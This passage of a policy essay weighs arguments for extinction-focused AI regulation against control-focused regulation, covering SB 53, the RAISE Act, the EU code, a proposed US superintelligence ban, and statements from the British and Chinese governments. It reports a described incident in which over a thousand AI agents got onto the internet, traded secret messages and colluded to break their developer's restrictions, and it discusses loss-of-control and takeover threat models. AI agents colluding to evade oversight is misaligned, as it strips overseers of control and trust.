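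Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they think estimates of extinction risk are such beliefs.

Nobody can show that the risk is 10 percent or that it is negligible, and a government that does nothing is acting as if it were negligible. This is a good objection to doing nothing, but it doesn't establish what the government should do instead. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would make sense across a wide range of estimates of the risk.

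The uncertainty matters more when the policy is more drastic. At $10 million for each death prevented, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A testing law that cost $3.4 billion a year and removed a tenth of the annual risk of extinction would be worth its cost if that risk were above one in 100,000. A ban that cost $3.4 trillion a year in lost growth and removed half of the annual risk would be worth its cost only if that risk were above one in 500.

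In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecaster with an excellent record put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Spread evenly over the period, these are about one in 20,000 and one in 2,600 a year. Hubinger's 10 percent over a decade is about one in 100 a year. All three estimates justify the testing law, but only Hubinger's justifies the ban. The costs and effects of both laws are invented. A longtermist would also count the value of future generations, which could justify the ban at any of these estimates, but this would bring back the kind of controversial premise Narayanan and Kapoor think a democracy should avoid.

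Governments can also plan without probabilities. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but recommends using other tools for handling uncertainty alongside them. For instance, a government could choose the policy it would regret least if that choice turned out to be wrong. It would still have to judge which possibilities to take seriously, since it would also regret being unprepared for an alien invasion.

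### The case for saying it plainly

Nate Soares thinks that people who expect AI to kill everyone should say so. His 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is especially for people who work in AI policy. Many of them talk to officials about cyberattacks or biological weapons instead, because extinction sounds too strange.

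One of Soares's reasons is that listeners are good at picking up social cues. If a speaker seems ashamed of the idea that AI could kill everyone, listeners will treat it as shameful, and if the speaker treats it as a serious and fairly obvious danger, they are more likely to do the same. Soares suspects that people mistake their discomfort at departing from the consensus for evidence that doing so would go badly. In his experience, officials often respond well to candor. He also thinks audiences notice when an advocate's stated concern isn't the real one, and then distrust the rest of what the advocate says.

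Softening the message can also mislead people about what to do. An official who hears only about cyberattacks may reasonably conclude that better cyber defenses are enough. If the advocate actually fears an AI takeover, the official has agreed to the wrong policy because the advocate didn't mention that fear.

The evidence for the effect on officials is mostly anecdotal. Soares has had many of these conversations, but the people willing to have them may be unusually open to the subject, and some may be polite in person but skeptical afterward. He also points to the endorsements that his book with Yudkowsky received from former national security officials, but officials who found the book absurd presumably declined to endorse it.

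The argument about honesty is stronger, but it doesn't support an extinction message for everyone. If speakers should say what they believe, someone who shares Soares's expectations should talk about extinction. Someone who expects a takeover to leave most people alive should talk about losing control, and someone who mainly fears a dictator with an army of robots should talk about that. Campaigning on concentration of power to attract allies would be honest only for someone who also thought it a major danger.

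### What the laws guard against

The two most prominent American state laws on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models all date from 2025. All three cover harms far less severe than extinction.

| Measure | Dangers covered | Smallest harm that counts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A model gives expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
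| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June | A model enables the creation or use of such a weapon, or does something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |
| The EU code of practice | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | No number; the risk must be able to spread widely and have a significant impact in the EU |

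New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law.

Fifty deaths or serious injuries is roughly the toll of a bad train crash, and extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people. But these thresholds are minimums, so a company that has to assess the risk of a disease killing 51 people also has to assess the risk of one killing everyone.

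There are good reasons to set the threshold so low. If a law covered only extinction, a company could argue that the chance of it was negligible, and no regulator could prove otherwise. No one could learn from experience either, because no one would survive the first event that met the definition. Investigators can examine an incident with 50 victims, courts can attribute it to a particular model, and it might be a warning of something worse.

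Politics also pushed California in this direction. SB 1047, which OpenAI and Google had opposed, covered mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report emphasized evidence and transparency. SB 53, which followed, mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't use the word "extinction", but its findings name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible catastrophes, so people who worry about extinction got much of what they wanted.

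SB 53 offers less protection against permanent losses that kill few people. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only deaths, serious injuries and property damage from a single incident. Gradual disempowerment would involve no single incident, and might involve no injuries. A coup carried out by robot soldiers on a president's orders would probably also fall outside the definition, since the robots would be under human oversight and would not be evading anyone's control. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government.

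The EU code comes closer. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and sets no minimum number of deaths. Harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. When companies look for further risks, the code also has them consider whether the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse, a question the American laws omit.

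### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much more drastic law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligent AI permanently, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison.

The sponsors' first announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), relies mainly on the risk of losing control of AI. It describes an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also warns that biological weapons designed with AI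 could kill tens of millions of people. That would be an enormous catastrophe, but over 99 percent of humanity would survive.

In Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, superintelligence includes any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing the US government. By September 23, when they unveiled the bill, the definition had added destruction and covered the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Either is enough. A system that can match or exceed human abilities across the board would also qualify, even if it were harmless.

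Sanders used stronger language when he introduced the bill, calling AI an "existential threat to humanity". A Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill considered existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. But the case for the bill doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, because its sponsors mainly argue that nobody should build a machine that people can't control.

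The bill gives more weight to permanence than to the death toll. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would punish people for what a system might do rather than for harm it has done. It would outlaw any system with at least one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, including the ability to automate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can do this, so the bill would apparently ban existing products.

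This is a fair criticism of the drafting. It would also be a good reason to wait if the only danger were survivable disasters, because legislators could tighten the law after the first one. They could not do that after permanently losing control, so someone who fears a permanent loss has to act on what systems could do. Extinction is one such loss, but a permanent takeover that killed nobody would justify the same approach.

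Casar has since suggested starting with a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similarly broad bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, drafted by ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns explicitly about extinction. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills introduced by individual members very rarely become law. Neither bill's difficulties are strong evidence about how well extinction works as a message, since any ban this broad would face powerful opposition however its supporters defended it.

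### Human control in London and Beijing

On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his case without mentioning extinction. He fears a "tipping point" after which AI systems improve themselves in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling. He wants the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to agree on four safeguards:

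- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors.

Burnham relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he said the outlook was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist. An AI-assisted cyberattack had just forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline.

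So Burnham's argument rests almost entirely on loss of control, with survivable cyberattacks as evidence that the problem is urgent. He only has to show that oversight is falling behind, which lets him avoid the dispute over probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor raise. But his argument also leaves the stakes vague, and a listener could conclude that the worst result would be more outages like the one at the ministry.

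The Chinese government has used similar language. After the Anthropic researchers' warnings in September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", but did not repeat the claim that AI might kill everyone.

In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, went further. Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) warns that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, *Qiushi* published a shorter version, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), which kept the warning.

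The threat to survival takes up one clause of a long essay, at the end of a paragraph about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. That paragraph concludes that no country can manage such risks alone. The essay then turns to inequality, objecting that a few rich countries have 87 percent of large AI models and 91 percent of the industry's venture investment. Its remedies include computing power and training for developing countries, an end to unilateral export controls, and a bigger role for the United Nations. It proposes starting with uncontroversial projects such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

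All of these recommendations would still make sense without the clause about survival. They rest mainly on the risk of catastrophes that cross borders and on China's interest in having more say over the rules. A government that thought extinction was the main problem would probably not begin with weather forecasts. The clause still matters, because it shows that an official Chinese journal is willing to discuss the danger.

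The essay also says that AI must always remain under human control, which is almost exactly Burnham's principle. Since both governments already accept it, control is a more promising basis for an international agreement than extinction. But they may not mean the same thing by it. Burnham wants elected governments to shape AI's future, and China's government is not elected. President Trump offered a third version in September, in a post quoted in the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), where he wrote that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president. All three versions would keep humans in charge, but an agreement that went no further would not prevent a permanent dictatorship.
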